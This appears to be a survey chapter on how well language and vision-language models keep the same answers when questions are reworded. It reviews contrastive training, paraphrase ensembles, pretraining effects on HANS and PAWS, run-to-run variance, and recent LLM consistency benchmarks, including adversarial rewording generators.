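The model turns each combination of image and question into a vector z. For example i, the contrastive loss is

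L_i = −Σ_p α_ip · ln( exp(s_ip/τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(s_ik/τ) ) / Σ_p α_ip,

where s_ij is the cosine similarity between z_i and z_j. The sum over p covers all the examples in the batch with the same correct answer as i, and the sum over k covers every other example in the batch. The constant τ controls how strongly small differences in similarity count. The weight α_ip is larger than 1 if p is a paraphrase of i and equal to 1 if p just has the same answer. The model is therefore under more pressure to match two wordings of "What is in the basket?" than to match two unrelated questions that both have the answer "banana".

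Suppose a batch contains one paraphrase with similarity 0.8 and one question with a different answer and similarity 0.6, and τ is 0.1. The fraction in the formula is then e⁸/(e⁸ + e⁶), or 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. If the similarity of the question with a different answer rises to 0.9, the fraction falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. A model that gives every input the same vector would have a loss of 0.69, so the contrastive loss, unlike a consistency loss, does not reward a constant output. The model still needs the ordinary task loss to learn which answer belongs to which vector.

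For the questions with different answers, Kant and colleagues chose some about the same image, some with similar wording, and the rest at random. A model that ignored the image would confuse similarly worded questions about different images, and one that ignored the question would confuse different questions about the same image. The researchers alternated between batches for the contrastive loss and batches for the task loss. This worked slightly better than using both losses in every step, and much better than training with the contrastive loss first and the task loss afterwards.

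Adding the back-translated questions as ordinary training data raised the model's CS(4) from 51.82 to 52.36. Adding the contrastive loss, which links each question to its paraphrases, raised it to 53.99, a gain about three times as large. Standard VQA accuracy rose by 0.78 points.

But the two steps together gained only about 2 points. Kant and colleagues started from a newer model design that, trained without any paraphrases, already scored higher on CS(4) than BUTD, Pythia or BAN did after cycle-consistent training. On this test, choosing a better model mattered more than any of the training methods.

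### Answering several wordings at once

Dong, Mallinson and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Paraphrase for Question Answering*, took a different approach, in which the system also paraphrases each question when it answers. It puts every version to the question-answering model and combines the results:

p(a | q) = Σ_{q′} p(a | q′) · p(q′ | q).

The sum covers the original question q and all its paraphrases. The first factor is the probability that the question-answering model gives answer a for wording q′. The second is a weight from a scoring network, and the weights add up to 1. For example, suppose the original question and two paraphrases have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model gives an answer a probability of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.7 for them. The combined probability is 0.20 + 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.61, so the system can choose this answer even though its probability for the original wording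 was only 0.4.

The paraphrases came from PPDB (the phrase database that Gan and Ng also used), back-translation through German, and rules extracted from groups of similar questions on the website WikiAnswers. The researchers trained the scoring network and the question-answering model together on questions and correct answers, without labeling paraphrases as good or bad, so a paraphrase gained weight if it tended to lead to the right answer.

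Two of their tests required looking up answers in Freebase, a large database of facts. The table gives average F1 scores.

| Method | GraphQuestions | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| No paraphrases | 15.9 | 48.5 |
| Paraphrases added to the training data | 16.3 | 48.7 |
| Equal weight for every wording | 16.1 | 48.8 |
| Weights from a separately trained paraphrase detector | 18.4 | 49.6 |
| Weights trained together with the question-answering model | 20.4 | 50.7 |

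Simply adding paraphrases to the training data, or weighting them all equally, gained almost nothing, probably because many of the paraphrases were poor. For example, the system's top paraphrases of a question about Shaquille O'Neal's team included "what team have we play shaq". A separate paraphrase detector helped, and joint training helped more. This suggests that the best wording for a system is not always the one closest in meaning to the original. The system couldn't answer "what sort of part do queen play in concert", but it could when "part" was replaced with "role", the word used in the matching Freebase entry.

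The learned weights in that example are almost equal, at 0.066 for the original wording and 0.085 for the best paraphrase. Part of the gain over equal weights may therefore come from changes to the question-answering model during joint training rather than from the weights themselves.

Even when a system combines wordings, two users who ask the same thing differently can get different answers, because the paraphrases and their weights depend on the question each user typed. Dong and colleagues measured only how often the answers were right. The method also takes more computation to run, because the system has to answer every paraphrase, and a typical GraphQuestions question had about 19. Gan and Ng preferred augmentation partly because it adds computation only during training.

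## Whether pretraining made models more robust to rewording

In the BERT era, pretrained models scored higher than earlier ones on nearly every set of reworded inputs, so pretraining seemed to help. But they still lost accuracy on reworded questions. Sen and Saffari, for example, lowered BERT's score by up to 6 F1 points by adding a single filler word, though they tested no older model for comparison.

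The two answers are compatible because "more robust" can mean different things. Pretraining could raise a model's accuracy on rewrites, make rewording change its answers less often, or help it learn from the rare training examples that contradict a shortcut. The evidence for higher accuracy is strong. The evidence for fewer changed answers comes mostly from one comparison of models that answer questions about images. Faster learning from rare examples is clear on HANS but barely visible on PAWS.

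### One set of scores, two verdicts

On the 1,062 ordinary paraphrases that Gan and Ng made from SQuAD questions, BERT lost 3.15 F1 points and BiDAF, which has no pretrained encoder, lost 3.34. By that measure, pretraining made almost no difference. But BERT started much closer to a perfect score, so its shortfall from 100 grew by about 34%, from 9.22 to 12.37, while BiDAF's grew by about 14%, from 23.15 to 26.49. The table shows both measures, and the loss as a share of the original score, for both of Gan and Ng's test sets.

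| Test set | Model | F1 points lost | Share of original score lost | Growth of the shortfall from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,062 paraphrases | BERT | 3.15 | 3.5% | 34% |
| | DrQA | 2.00 | 2.6% | 8% |
| | BiDAF | 3.34 | 4.3% | 14% |
| 56 questions reworded to mislead | BERT | 26.13 | 29% | 244% |
| | DrQA | 32.08 | 40% | 169% |
| | BiDAF | 43.25 | 53% | 234% |

On the 56 questions, BERT lost the fewest points, but its shortfall grew the most proportionally. On the paraphrases, DrQA did best by all three measures, even though it had no pretrained encoder.

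Part of the percentage growth in BERT's errors comes from its having fewer errors to begin with. Suppose that rewording turns 5% of any model's right answers wrong and 5% of its wrong answers right. A model that gets 900 of 1,000 questions right loses 45 and gains 5, so its errors rise from 100 to 140, or by 40%. A model that gets 800 right loses 40 and gains 10, so its errors rise from 200 to 230, or by 15%. The two models are equally sensitive to wording, but the more accurate one has a much larger percentage increase in errors. The gap between 34% and 14% is therefore no evidence that BERT was more sensitive than BiDAF. The 34% figure is still useful to someone deploying BERT, because it shows how much the ordinary test score understates the errors that users will meet.

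DrQA's good result is doubtful because Gan and Ng's total scores don't show how many answers changed. DrQA lost a net 22 exact answers on the paraphrases, compared with 40 for BERT. If about a tenth of a model's answers switched between right and wrong, chance alone would typically move its net loss by about 10 in either direction, so a gap of 18 is not firm evidence that DrQA was more robust.

### Text from a different source

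In the broadest comparison of the two generations, *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) changed the source of the test text rather than rewording it. They trained thirteen models on text from one source and tested them on text from that source and from another. For example, models trained on film critics' short verdicts in SST-2 were also tested on ordinary viewers' full-length reviews from IMDb. The seven data sets covered sentiment, textual entailment, reading comprehension and sentence similarity.

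The table shows four of the tests. Each cell gives the score on the familiar source, then the score on the new one. The film-review scores are accuracies, and the similarity scores are correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100. The ConvNet, which processes short runs of neighboring words, and the LSTM both started from ready-made word vectors. RoBERTa is the large version.

| Trained on → tested on | LSTM | ConvNet | BERT base | BERT large | RoBERTa |
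|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → IMDb reviews | 87.5, 78.0 | 85.3, 81.0 | 91.9, 87.5 | 93.6, 88.3 | 95.6, 92.8 |
| IMDb → SST-2 reviews | 89.9, 63.7 | 91.0, 83.0 | 91.8, 87.6 | 92.9, 88.6 | 94.3, 91.0 |
| Image → video captions (similarity) | 75.7, 38.3 | 81.8, 62.0 | 91.8, 89.5 | 92.8, 90.5 | 94.2, 94.3 |
| Headlines → news sentences (similarity) | 66.2, −1.9 | 67.4, 9.8 | 87.0, 69.9 | 88.3, 63.6 | 91.3, 75.5 |

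The older networks lost nearly all their skill at judging similarity when tested on other news sentences instead of headlines, while the pretrained models kept most of theirs. But the ConvNet lost no more than BERT when tested on IMDb instead of SST-2, and on restaurant reviews sorted by cuisine, the older networks mostly lost only a few points too.

Hendrycks and colleagues could not fully explain the advantage. They argue that pretrained models' higher accuracy on familiar text doesn't explain it, because higher accuracy there doesn't reliably reduce the accuracy lost on unfamiliar text. The amount of training text is not a sufficient explanation either. GloVe, one of the two sets of word vectors they gave the older networks, was trained on about 840 billion words and word pieces, compared with about 3 billion for BERT. Part of the difference may be that GloVe stores one fixed vector per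 word, while BERT's vector for a word depends on the sentence around it.

These results show that pretrained models handled unfamiliar ways of writing better, which is relevant to rewording. But texts from a new source also differ in topic and length, and the tests contain no pairs of texts with the same meaning, so they can't show whether pretrained models change their answers less often when a text is reworded. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out paraphrase attacks, arguing that adversarial examples often have little to do with performance in real use.

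### Fewer changed answers about images

*A Closer Look at the Robustness of Vision-and-Language Pre-trained Models* (Li, Gan and Liu, 2020) tested UNITER, a model pretrained on pairs of images and texts and then fine-tuned to answer questions, on VQA-Rephrasings, where people had reworded each question three times. UNITER's base version scored 64.56% and its large version 67.64%. The best earlier result was 56.59%, from BAN after cycle-consistent training.

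That gap of 8 points is too large, because the two figures seem to cover different questions. BAN's 56.59% is its accuracy on the rewordings alone, while UNITER's accuracy seems to include the original questions. Li and colleagues give the size of their test set as 162,000 questions, which includes the originals. UNITER's scores also fit this reading. Its CS(1), the share of all four wordings that it got right under the lenient scoring rule, is 6.7 points above its reported accuracy, and the models of Shah and colleagues showed the same margin between CS(1) and accuracy when the average included the originals. With that margin, BAN's accuracy would be about 59%, so the base version of UNITER was ahead by about 5.5 points.

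For each model, the table shows the share of groups in which correctness depended on the wording, calculated from the four consensus scores that Li and colleagues report.

| Model | CS(1) | Groups with all four right | Groups with mixed results | Groups with all four wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAN, cycle-consistent training | 65.8 | 48.2 | 32.1 | 19.7 |
| UNITER, base | 71.3 | 56.3 | 26.8 | 16.9 |
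| UNITER, large | 74.4 | 60.9 | 23.9 | 15.3 |

UNITER answered more questions correctly and also switched less often between right and wrong when the wording changed. The share of mixed groups, those with both right and wrong answers, fell from about 32% to 24%. This drop is the best evidence that pretrained models changed their answers less, although it doesn't count changes from one wrong answer to another.

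The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. UNITER also differs from BAN in its architecture, and Li and colleagues did not train a UNITER from scratch. They attribute its advantage to the variety of text in its pretraining data, which is plausible but untested. Another pretrained model, LXMERT, scored 67.20% on VQA-Rephrasings, but its pretraining data included questions from the VQA validation set, the source of that benchmark's questions.

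The results of two of their other tests were unfavorable to pretraining. When an edit removed an irrelevant object from a picture, the base version of UNITER changed 8.47% of its answers, while SAAA, the simple older baseline, changed 7.53%. On a set of yes/no questions that pairs similar questions with different answers, the base version scored exactly 50%, no better than guessing, and the large version scored 55.95%.

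### Learning from a few exceptions

BERT had also scored lower on PAWS and HANS because it missed small differences in meaning. Tu and colleagues asked why pretraining helped on one of these sets but not the other. Besides the usual models, they trained a copy of BERT from random starting weights to separate the effect of pretraining from that of the architecture. They ran every model five times. The table gives average accuracies, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets for HANS and PAWS.

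| Model | HANS | PAWS, Quora part | MNLI | Quora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base, no pretraining | 49.9 (0.2) | 40.6 (1.9) | 67.9 | 83.0 |
| BERT base | 62.5 (3.4) | 36.1 (0.8) | 84.5 | 90.8 |
| BERT large | 71.4 (0.6) | 40.1 (1.8) | 86.2 | 91.3 |
| RoBERTa base | 74.1 (0.9) | 42.6 (1.9) | 87.4 | 91.5 |
| RoBERTa large | 77.1 (1.6) | 39.5 (4.8) | 89.1 | 89.0 |

A model that always follows the shortcuts gets only the easy half of HANS right and scores 50%, as BERT without pretraining did. Pretrained BERT scored 62.5%, so it got about a quarter of the hard half right if it made no mistakes on the easy half. On PAWS, pretraining lowered BERT's accuracy from 40.6% to 36.1%. All the models scored below chance, and BERT without pretraining may have done slightly better only because it had learned the word-overlap shortcut less thoroughly.

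Tu and colleagues traced the gains on HANS to the training data. They found 727 pairs in MNLI in which every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first, but the first does not imply the second. They then removed non-implied pairs from the training set, starting with those that had the most overlap. After they had removed 6.4% of the training set, most of the pretrained models scored about chance on HANS, as low as models without pretraining. Removing the same number of random examples did not cause such a drop. Pretraining had therefore let the models learn from a small number of exceptions, which BERT without pretraining could not do, but it had not taught them to ignore word overlap in general.

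In a second experiment, Tu and colleagues trained BERT on Quora and three entailment data sets, including HANS, at the same time, which raised its accuracy on PAWS from 36.1% to 45.9%. Removing just 228 of the roughly 364,000 Quora pairs, all non-paraphrases with complete word overlap, lowered it to 38.2%, while removing 228 random pairs lowered it only to 44.3%. The other tasks had thus helped BERT mainly by making it learn more from these few exceptions in the Quora data.

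The exceptions also take longer to learn. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI and Quora pairs stopped rising after about three passes through the training data, but accuracy on HANS and PAWS kept rising until about the tenth. Developers commonly stop training when accuracy on ordinary pairs levels off, so they miss much of this gain.

Pretraining mattered much less when models had thousands of exceptions to learn from. When Zhang and colleagues trained BERT and DIIN, which has no pretrained encoder, on about 12,000 PAWS pairs, DIIN came within about a point of BERT and learned about as fast. So pretrained models learned faster from exceptions on HANS, where a few hundred were available and the patterns were simple, but not clearly on PAWS. Neither data set measures over-sensitivity. A model that learns to notice swapped words becomes less over-stable but could still change its answer when someone adds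 "really" to a question.

### Whether larger models did better

Larger models did better on HANS, where BERT-large scored 9 points higher than BERT-base and RoBERTa-large scored 3 points higher than RoBERTa-base. The large UNITER also had fewer mixed groups than the small one. In the study by Xu and colleagues, BERT-large scored 23 points higher than BERT-base on Gan and Ng's 56 misleading questions, a gap of only about 13 questions.

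In other tests, larger models were no more robust. RoBERTa large did slightly worse on PAWS than RoBERTa base, with scores that varied widely between runs. Hendrycks and colleagues found that larger versions of BERT did not have smaller losses on text from a new source. In the test on headlines, BERT large lost 24.7 points, compared with 17.1 for BERT base. Compressing a model seemed to make it less robust. DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT, lost 10.2 points when it moved from CNN to Daily Mail articles, compared with 6.6 for BERT base.

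More pretraining text improved robustness more consistently than more parameters did. RoBERTa learned from about ten times as much text as BERT, and its base version beat BERT base by 12 points on HANS and 6 on PAWS. The large version also lost less than BERT large in all four tests in the table of text sources. In the CheckList tests by Ribeiro and colleagues, however, RoBERTa did far worse than BERT when one question was active and the other passive, though it recognized a reworded question as a duplicate far more often.

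### Different results from the same model

Some of these differences may be due to chance. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the small output layer. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. Accuracy on the HANS pairs where the overlap shortcut fails ranged from 5% to 55%, with an average of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points. It ranged from 0% to 66% on sentences with subject and object swapped.

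With that much variation, one run of each model is weak evidence of which is better. If two models are equally good and each has a standard deviation of 12 points, the difference between single runs has a standard deviation of about 17 points, so a gap of 30 would not be very surprising. Tu and colleagues averaged five runs, which reduces the standard deviation of each model's average to about 5 points. Their overall HANS scores vary even less, because the most variable pairs make up only a sixth of the set.

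Longer training seems to raise the average without removing the variation. McCoy and colleagues made three passes through the training data, and Tu and colleagues made twenty. After twenty passes, BERT base averaged 75.8% on all the overlap pairs in HANS, which implies about 52% on the hard half if it got all of the easy half right. The standard deviation on the hard half would then be about 10 points, close to the 12 that McCoy and colleagues found.

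The good and bad runs may have reached different kinds of solution. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on the same 100 models, which found that runs relying on word overlap and runs using sentence structure lie in separate basins, which are regions of parameter settings with low training loss.

Larger models can also vary more between fine-tuning runs on ordinary test data. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs each of BERT base and BERT large on MRPC, a set of sentence pairs labeled as paraphrases or not. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 points for the base model and 2.24 for the large one. The 15% of base-model runs that did best on validation data were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set. Selecting runs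 by MNLI score would probably do little for HANS either, since 100 models within 1.2 points of each other on MNLI were up to 50 points apart on the overlap pairs.

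## Which findings held for large language models

Researchers have run the older kinds of test on large language models, such as GPT-3 (2020) and its successors, and most of the earlier findings hold at least in part. But the test has changed, which affects how to interpret the new results. BERT and its relatives chose a label or copied words from a passage, while a large language model takes the task as an instruction in ordinary language and usually writes its answer as free text.

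### What changed in the test

In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), Cho, Ruberto and Terragni collected 191 metamorphic relations from 44 earlier papers. They ran 36 of them on Llama 3.1 70B, the open model Hermes 2 and a 2023 version of GPT-4. The changes to the input text resemble CheckList's and include typos, synonyms and switches between active and passive voice. The four tasks were answering questions about SQuAD 2.0 passages, textual entailment, sentiment analysis, and relation extraction, which means naming the relationship between two people or things in a text. They ran about 560,000 tests in all. *LLMORPH* (2026) describes the software, which needs only a list of unlabeled texts.

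The input to a large language model has two parts, the instruction and the text it applies to. Cho and colleagues changed only the text, because rewording the instruction would test something else.

Comparing free-text answers is harder than comparing labels, because two answers can differ in wording and still agree. Cho and colleagues turned the answers into vectors with a sentence encoder and counted two answers as the same if their similarity was above 0.8. They chose this threshold by checking a preliminary sample by hand, so that the test would keep three quarters of the real failures.

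A fine-tuned classifier always gives the same output for the same input, so a flip must come from the rewrite. A large language model usually picks each word at random according to its probabilities, so its answer can change even when the prompt doesn't. Its flip rate therefore needs a baseline, which one of the 36 relations provides by repeating the input unchanged. The table gives the share of pairs whose outputs did not match, averaged over the three models.

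| Change to the text | Outputs that did not match |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Different capitalization | 10% |
| Active to passive, or the reverse | 15% |
| Back-translation | 16% |
| Paraphrase written by Hermes 2 | 17% |
| Synonyms | 19% |
| Keyboard mistakes | 21% |

More than half of the 17% failure rate for paraphrases could thus have occurred without any rewording. The true effect of paraphrasing is probably somewhat larger than the remaining 7 points, because relation extraction and sentiment, the tasks with the highest failure rates, make up 46% of the unchanged pairs but only 22% of the paraphrased ones. Cho and colleagues conclude that random variation is not a major concern, but quoting the 17% alone would overstate the effect of rewording.

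Language models now also write many of the rewrites and judge whether they preserve the meaning. Cho and colleagues used Hermes 2 to write the paraphrases in their study, although it was one of the models they tested, and they did not formally check the paraphrases.

### Accuracy hides inconsistent answers: held

Earlier visual question-answering models with nearly equal accuracy differed greatly in how well they handled rewording. Cho and colleagues compared their test results with the correct labels to see what accuracy misses in language models. When a model's first answer was right, its answer to a paraphrase failed to match about 14% of the time, compared with about 6% when the input was repeated. An ordinary accuracy test would not have caught these mismatches because it scores only the first answer.

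In one case, the 2023 version of GPT-4 had to decide whether a text implied that a man was performing. It correctly answered "neutral", since he could have been playing at home, but switched to "entailment" when the text was paraphrased. By contrast, in 24% of the paraphrase tests, the answers before and after paraphrasing matched, but the original answer was wrong.

Studies of reworded entailment problems show the same thing. For *Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models*, Verma and Lal (2023) built 1,126 pairs by running old competition data through a program that replaces words, then checked every pair by hand. They regard robustness to paraphrase as necessary but not sufficient for understanding language.

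Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, had people write 7,782 rewordings of 1,000 problems. In one problem, a woman is bowling, the hypothesis is that she is getting a strike, and the model must decide whether the ball falling in the gutter makes this more or less likely. If θ is the share of a problem's wordings that the model gets right, its consistency is the average over all problems of

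θ² + (1 − θ)².

This is the probability that the model gets two random wordings of a problem both right or both wrong. A model with 80% accuracy would score 1 if it got every wording right for 80% of the problems and every wording wrong for the rest. Its lowest possible score is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, which it would get if it answered 80% of the wordings of every problem correctly.

GPT-3 Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, saw 36 worked examples before each problem. Its accuracy was 51% to 53% on the four data sets, about the same as guessing, but its consistency was 79% to 91%. On the problems from SNLI, an entailment data set, Curie's accuracy was 51.3% and a fine-tuned RoBERTa's was 84.6%, but their consistency was similar, at 88.0% and 90.1%. Unlike the consensus score for questions about images, consistency gives a high score to a model that is wrong every time.

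When RoBERTa got one wording of an SNLI problem wrong, it would have gotten another wording right about 32% of the time. For Curie, the figure was about 12%, so most of its errors had little to do with wording.

In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) tested ten more recent models on multiple-choice questions with no accompanying passage. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each reworded every question once, giving three versions including the original. Each model received every version with the answer options in eight different orders, for a total of 24 prompts per question. To select the questions, Choi first ran Llama 3.1 8B on 31,610 of them and kept those where it got one or two of the three versions right in all eight orders. This left 10,274 questions, made up of 24% of the general knowledge questions and 39% of the math questions. Some of these may have been kept because of the order of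 the options rather than the wording, since a version counted as failed if the model got it wrong in just one order.

For each question, Choi takes the model's accuracy on each of the three versions and calculates the standard deviation σ of these three numbers. The score, called XParaCon, is

XParaCon = −log₂(average σ).

A higher score means more consistent answers, and each additional point halves the average spread. Accuracies in the table are percentages.

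| Model | General knowledge: accuracy | XParaCon | Math: accuracy | XParaCon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1 | 2.19 | 73.8 | 1.92 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.9 | 3.22 | 86.3 | 3.11 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 88.2 | 3.27 | 93.4 | 3.76 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.7 | 2.66 | 34.4 | 2.73 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85.5 | 3.12 | 89.9 | 3.44 |
| Qwen3 4B | 80.2 | 2.85 | 94.2 | 4.49 |
| Qwen3 30B | 86.6 | 3.14 | 93.5 | 4.03 |
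| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.0 | 3.38 | 91.5 | 4.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.6 | 3.43 | 95.9 | 5.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 86.1 | 3.34 | 94.1 | 4.20 |

Larger models are usually more consistent, with Qwen3 4B as the main exception. On math, its accuracy differs from Llama 3.1 405B's by less than a point, but its average spread is about 4.5 points, compared with about 7.4 for the larger model. Mistral 7B is more consistent than Llama 3.1 8B even though it gets fewer than half as many questions right.

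The top and bottom of the ranking are less informative. Llama 3.1 8B has the lowest scores partly because Choi selected the questions on which it was inconsistent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the highest scores, but it wrote a third of the question versions, and a model may do better on its own phrasing.

### Word overlap misleads: held for a small model from 2024

Zhang and colleagues found that BERT, trained on ordinary Quora questions, accepted nearly any two sentences with the same words as paraphrases. In *PARAPHRASUS*, Michail, Clematide and Opitz (2024) found a similar weakness in Llama 3 8B. They tested it on PAWS-X, a set of 2,000 PAWS pairs from Wikipedia in seven languages. Since 44% of the pairs are paraphrases, a program that always answered "no" would be wrong 44% of the time.

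Llama was wrong on 44.7% of the pairs when asked whether the sentences were "paraphrases", 40.7% when asked whether they were "semantically equivalent", and 38.1% when asked whether they were "expressing the same content". When first shown four solved PAWS examples, it was wrong on 33% to 39%. XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa fine-tuned on English PAWS pairs, was wrong on 15.2%.

Like BERT, Llama tends to mistake non-paraphrases for paraphrases. In a side experiment, it labeled the PAWS training pairs, 44% of which are paraphrases. With the first prompt, it accepted 79% of the pairs as paraphrases, so it wrongly accepted at least 35% of all the pairs. With the other two prompts, it accepted 59% and 56%.

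But PAWS-X gives a misleading picture of Llama's general ability. The PARAPHRASUS benchmark has ten data sets, some with only paraphrases and some with only pairs that differ in meaning. On five sets of pairs with different meanings, taken from work on entailment and sentence similarity, Llama with the first prompt wrongly accepted between 0.9% and 13.0% of pairs as paraphrases. XLM-R, which did best on PAWS-X, wrongly accepted between 7.2% and 46.6%. Averaged over the whole benchmark, Llama's error rate was 20.9% and XLM-R's was 27.5%.

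Llama also made the opposite mistake on simple changes of structure. With all three prompts, it rejected "The girl was saddened by the disaster" as a paraphrase of "The disaster saddened the girl". CheckList had found that BERT and RoBERTa failed on similar pairs of active and passive questions. The Llama results come from one model with 8 billion parameters, which the researchers ran in compressed form, so they are weak evidence about the much larger models of 2026.

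The tests of Cho and colleagues offer some evidence on over-stability in larger models. Replacing words with antonyms or adding a negation should change the output, but each of these two tests failed 27% of the time on average across three models. Some of these failures are probably false alarms, because adding "not" to a sentence that neither implies nor contradicts another often leaves that relation unchanged.

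### Worst-case results are far below average ones: held

SCPN's high success rate against classifiers depended on up to ten attempts per sentence. *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of repeated attempts directly by reporting error rates for one rewording and for the worst of five.

Their generator, also called Hallucination-R1, is a small language model, Qwen2.5 3B, which they trained to write rewordings that make another model answer wrongly. The training uses reinforcement learning: the generator writes several rewordings of a factual question, each receives a score, and the training makes high-scoring ones more likely. A first stage rewards only rewordings that keep the meaning and differ from one another. In the second stage, another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judges two things for each rewording: whether the meaning is the same, and whether the answer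 it elicits is right. The score is

R = 1 + d + w,

where d runs from 0 to 1 and ranks how much the rewording differs from the others, and w is 1 for a partly right answer and 2 for a wrong one. If the meaning has changed or the answer is still right, R is 0. The generator practiced on about 7,000 questions that Qwen2.5 3B had answered correctly.

Yu and colleagues then tested eight models on three sets of factual questions, counting only questions that each model had answered correctly in their original form. They switched off random sampling in the answering models, so that any change in an answer would come from the rewording. The table shows six of the models. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of these questions that the model got wrong after one rewording, and the second is the percentage it got wrong for at least one of five rewordings.

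| Model | SimpleQuestions | PopQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.1, 86.7 | 37.6, 82.2 | 48.0, 87.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.8, 71.1 | 36.5, 80.9 | 55.1, 87.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 34.6, 71.2 | 38.1, 81.9 | 48.4, 86.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.8, 51.4 | 46.3, 60.8 | 41.7, 54.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.1, 50.3 | 49.8, 65.4 | 41.9, 55.2 |
| GPT-5 | 9.9, 26.0 | 8.3, 17.6 | 6.2, 14.6 |

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, did much better than the others, but its error rate still more than doubled when an error on any of five rewordings counted as a failure. If its errors on the rewordings of a SimpleQuestions item were independent, an error rate of 9.9% on one rewording would rise to 41% across five. The actual figure is 26.0%, so its failures cluster on certain questions, as those of the earlier models did. The clustering is strongest for DeepSeek-V3, whose error rate on SimpleQuestions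 rises by only about 12 percentage points with four more rewordings.

Even the first figure in each cell is higher than ordinary users would see, because the generator had learned to cause errors and its instructions suggested techniques such as double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language. Some of the original correct answers may also have been lucky guesses. Qwen2.5 3B answered only 21% of SimpleQuestions correctly in their original wording, and a model that recalls a fact unreliably can easily get it wrong when the question is reworded.

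The special training seems to matter less than which model writes the rewordings. Yu and colleagues gave the same instructions to DeepSeek-V3, without the special training, and tested its rewordings of TruthfulQA questions on Qwen2.5 7B. A single rewording caused an error 50.8% of the time, compared with 45.5% for the trained generator. The worst of five rewordings caused an error 84.5% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the trained generator.

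### Many automatic rewrites are invalid: weakened

Large language models write better paraphrases than SCPN did. On TruthfulQA, the DeepSeek-V3 judge accepted 96.4% of DeepSeek-V3's own rewordings and 96.0% of those from Qwen2.5 32B. Among smaller models, Qwen2.5 3B kept the meaning in only 64.7% of cases before training. Qwen3 8B kept it in 98.7%, but only 5% of its rewordings reached the researchers' threshold for high diversity, so many were close to copies.

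Rewordings built to cause errors are valid less often. The judge accepted 87.5% of those from the trained generator. Yu and colleagues also asked graduate students to check the rewordings of 100 questions, with at least three students per pair, and the students accepted 83.0%. The 4.5-point gap is within the margin of error for so small a sample, but it matters for a strong model. On TruthfulQA, a single rewording made GPT-5 answer wrongly in 6.2% of cases. If the judge had accepted 4.5 invalid rewordings in every hundred, and GPT-5 had answered the altered questions correctly, most of its apparent errors would not be real errors.

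False alarms remain common. Cho and colleagues inspected 937 failures by hand and found that around 60% were real. The other 40% or so were false alarms, close to the 44% that Huang and colleagues found in 2022 for word-substitution attacks and CheckList's changes. Cho and colleagues say that using a language model to make the changes doesn't solve the problem. The 40% figure covers all kinds of changes, from typos to antonyms, so it doesn't give the false-alarm rate for paraphrases alone.

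Language models also don't always make the change that the tester asked for. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) reports an experiment that asked a 2023 version of ChatGPT to reword sentences in a particular way, such as by changing the word order. Fifteen people marked the results. The most common error was applying the wrong kind of rewording, and the changes that ChatGPT most often made by mistake or added unasked were to single words. A tester trying to measure a model's sensitivity to word order may therefore be measuring its sensitivity to synonyms.

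Automatic similarity scores are a poor check on whether rewrites preserve meaning. Jayawardena and Yapa had ChatGPT write nearly 3.5 million paraphrases and measured their similarity in meaning with eight sentence encoders. For one group of sentence pairs, the average similarity ranged from 63% to 99% depending on the encoder, so a fixed threshold would accept most of the pairs with one encoder and reject most with another. Choi describes no human check of the RoParQ rewordings and instead cites Llama 3.1 8B's similar accuracy on all three versions as evidence. On math, though, the model's accuracy was 59.7% on the original questions and 53.8% on Gemini's rewordings, which could mean either that the new wording was harder or that it changed the problems.

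Srikanth and colleagues checked every rewording by hand because the entailment model they had tried was too strict for rewordings that only have to keep the label. In their task, "The man saved 10% with a coupon" is a fair substitute for "The man got a discount", although it adds two details. They also had GPT-3 and a smaller paraphraser reword the same problems. These automatic rewordings were closer to the originals in vocabulary and structure than the ones people wrote, and RoBERTa was more consistent on them in three of the four data sets. Tests that rely on machine-written paraphrases can therefore also understate how often wording matters, even when the paraphrases are valid.

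### Training on rewrites helps mainly on similar rewrites: weakened

Researchers had mostly tested retrained models only on rewrites like those in the training data. On PARAPHRASUS, XLM-R trained on PAWS did well on PAWS-X but badly elsewhere, which shows how narrow the benefit of such training can be. Michail and colleagues tried to fix this by replacing some of the difficult non-paraphrases in the training data with random sentence pairs. Replacing a quarter of them lowered the overall error from 27.5% to 26.3%, but replacing three quarters raised it to 36.8%.

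Choi fine-tuned three small models on RoParQ's training questions, using a prompt with instructions to restate the question, write a paraphrase and verify that the same option was still correct before answering. Consistency rose in five of six comparisons. For Llama 3.1 8B on general knowledge, XParaCon rose from 2.19 to 2.63, meaning the average spread fell from 22 to 16 points. On math, the same model became more consistent, but its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 68.5%. Mistral 7B's accuracy on math rose from 34.4% to 40.5%, while its XParaCon fell from 2.73 to 2.62.

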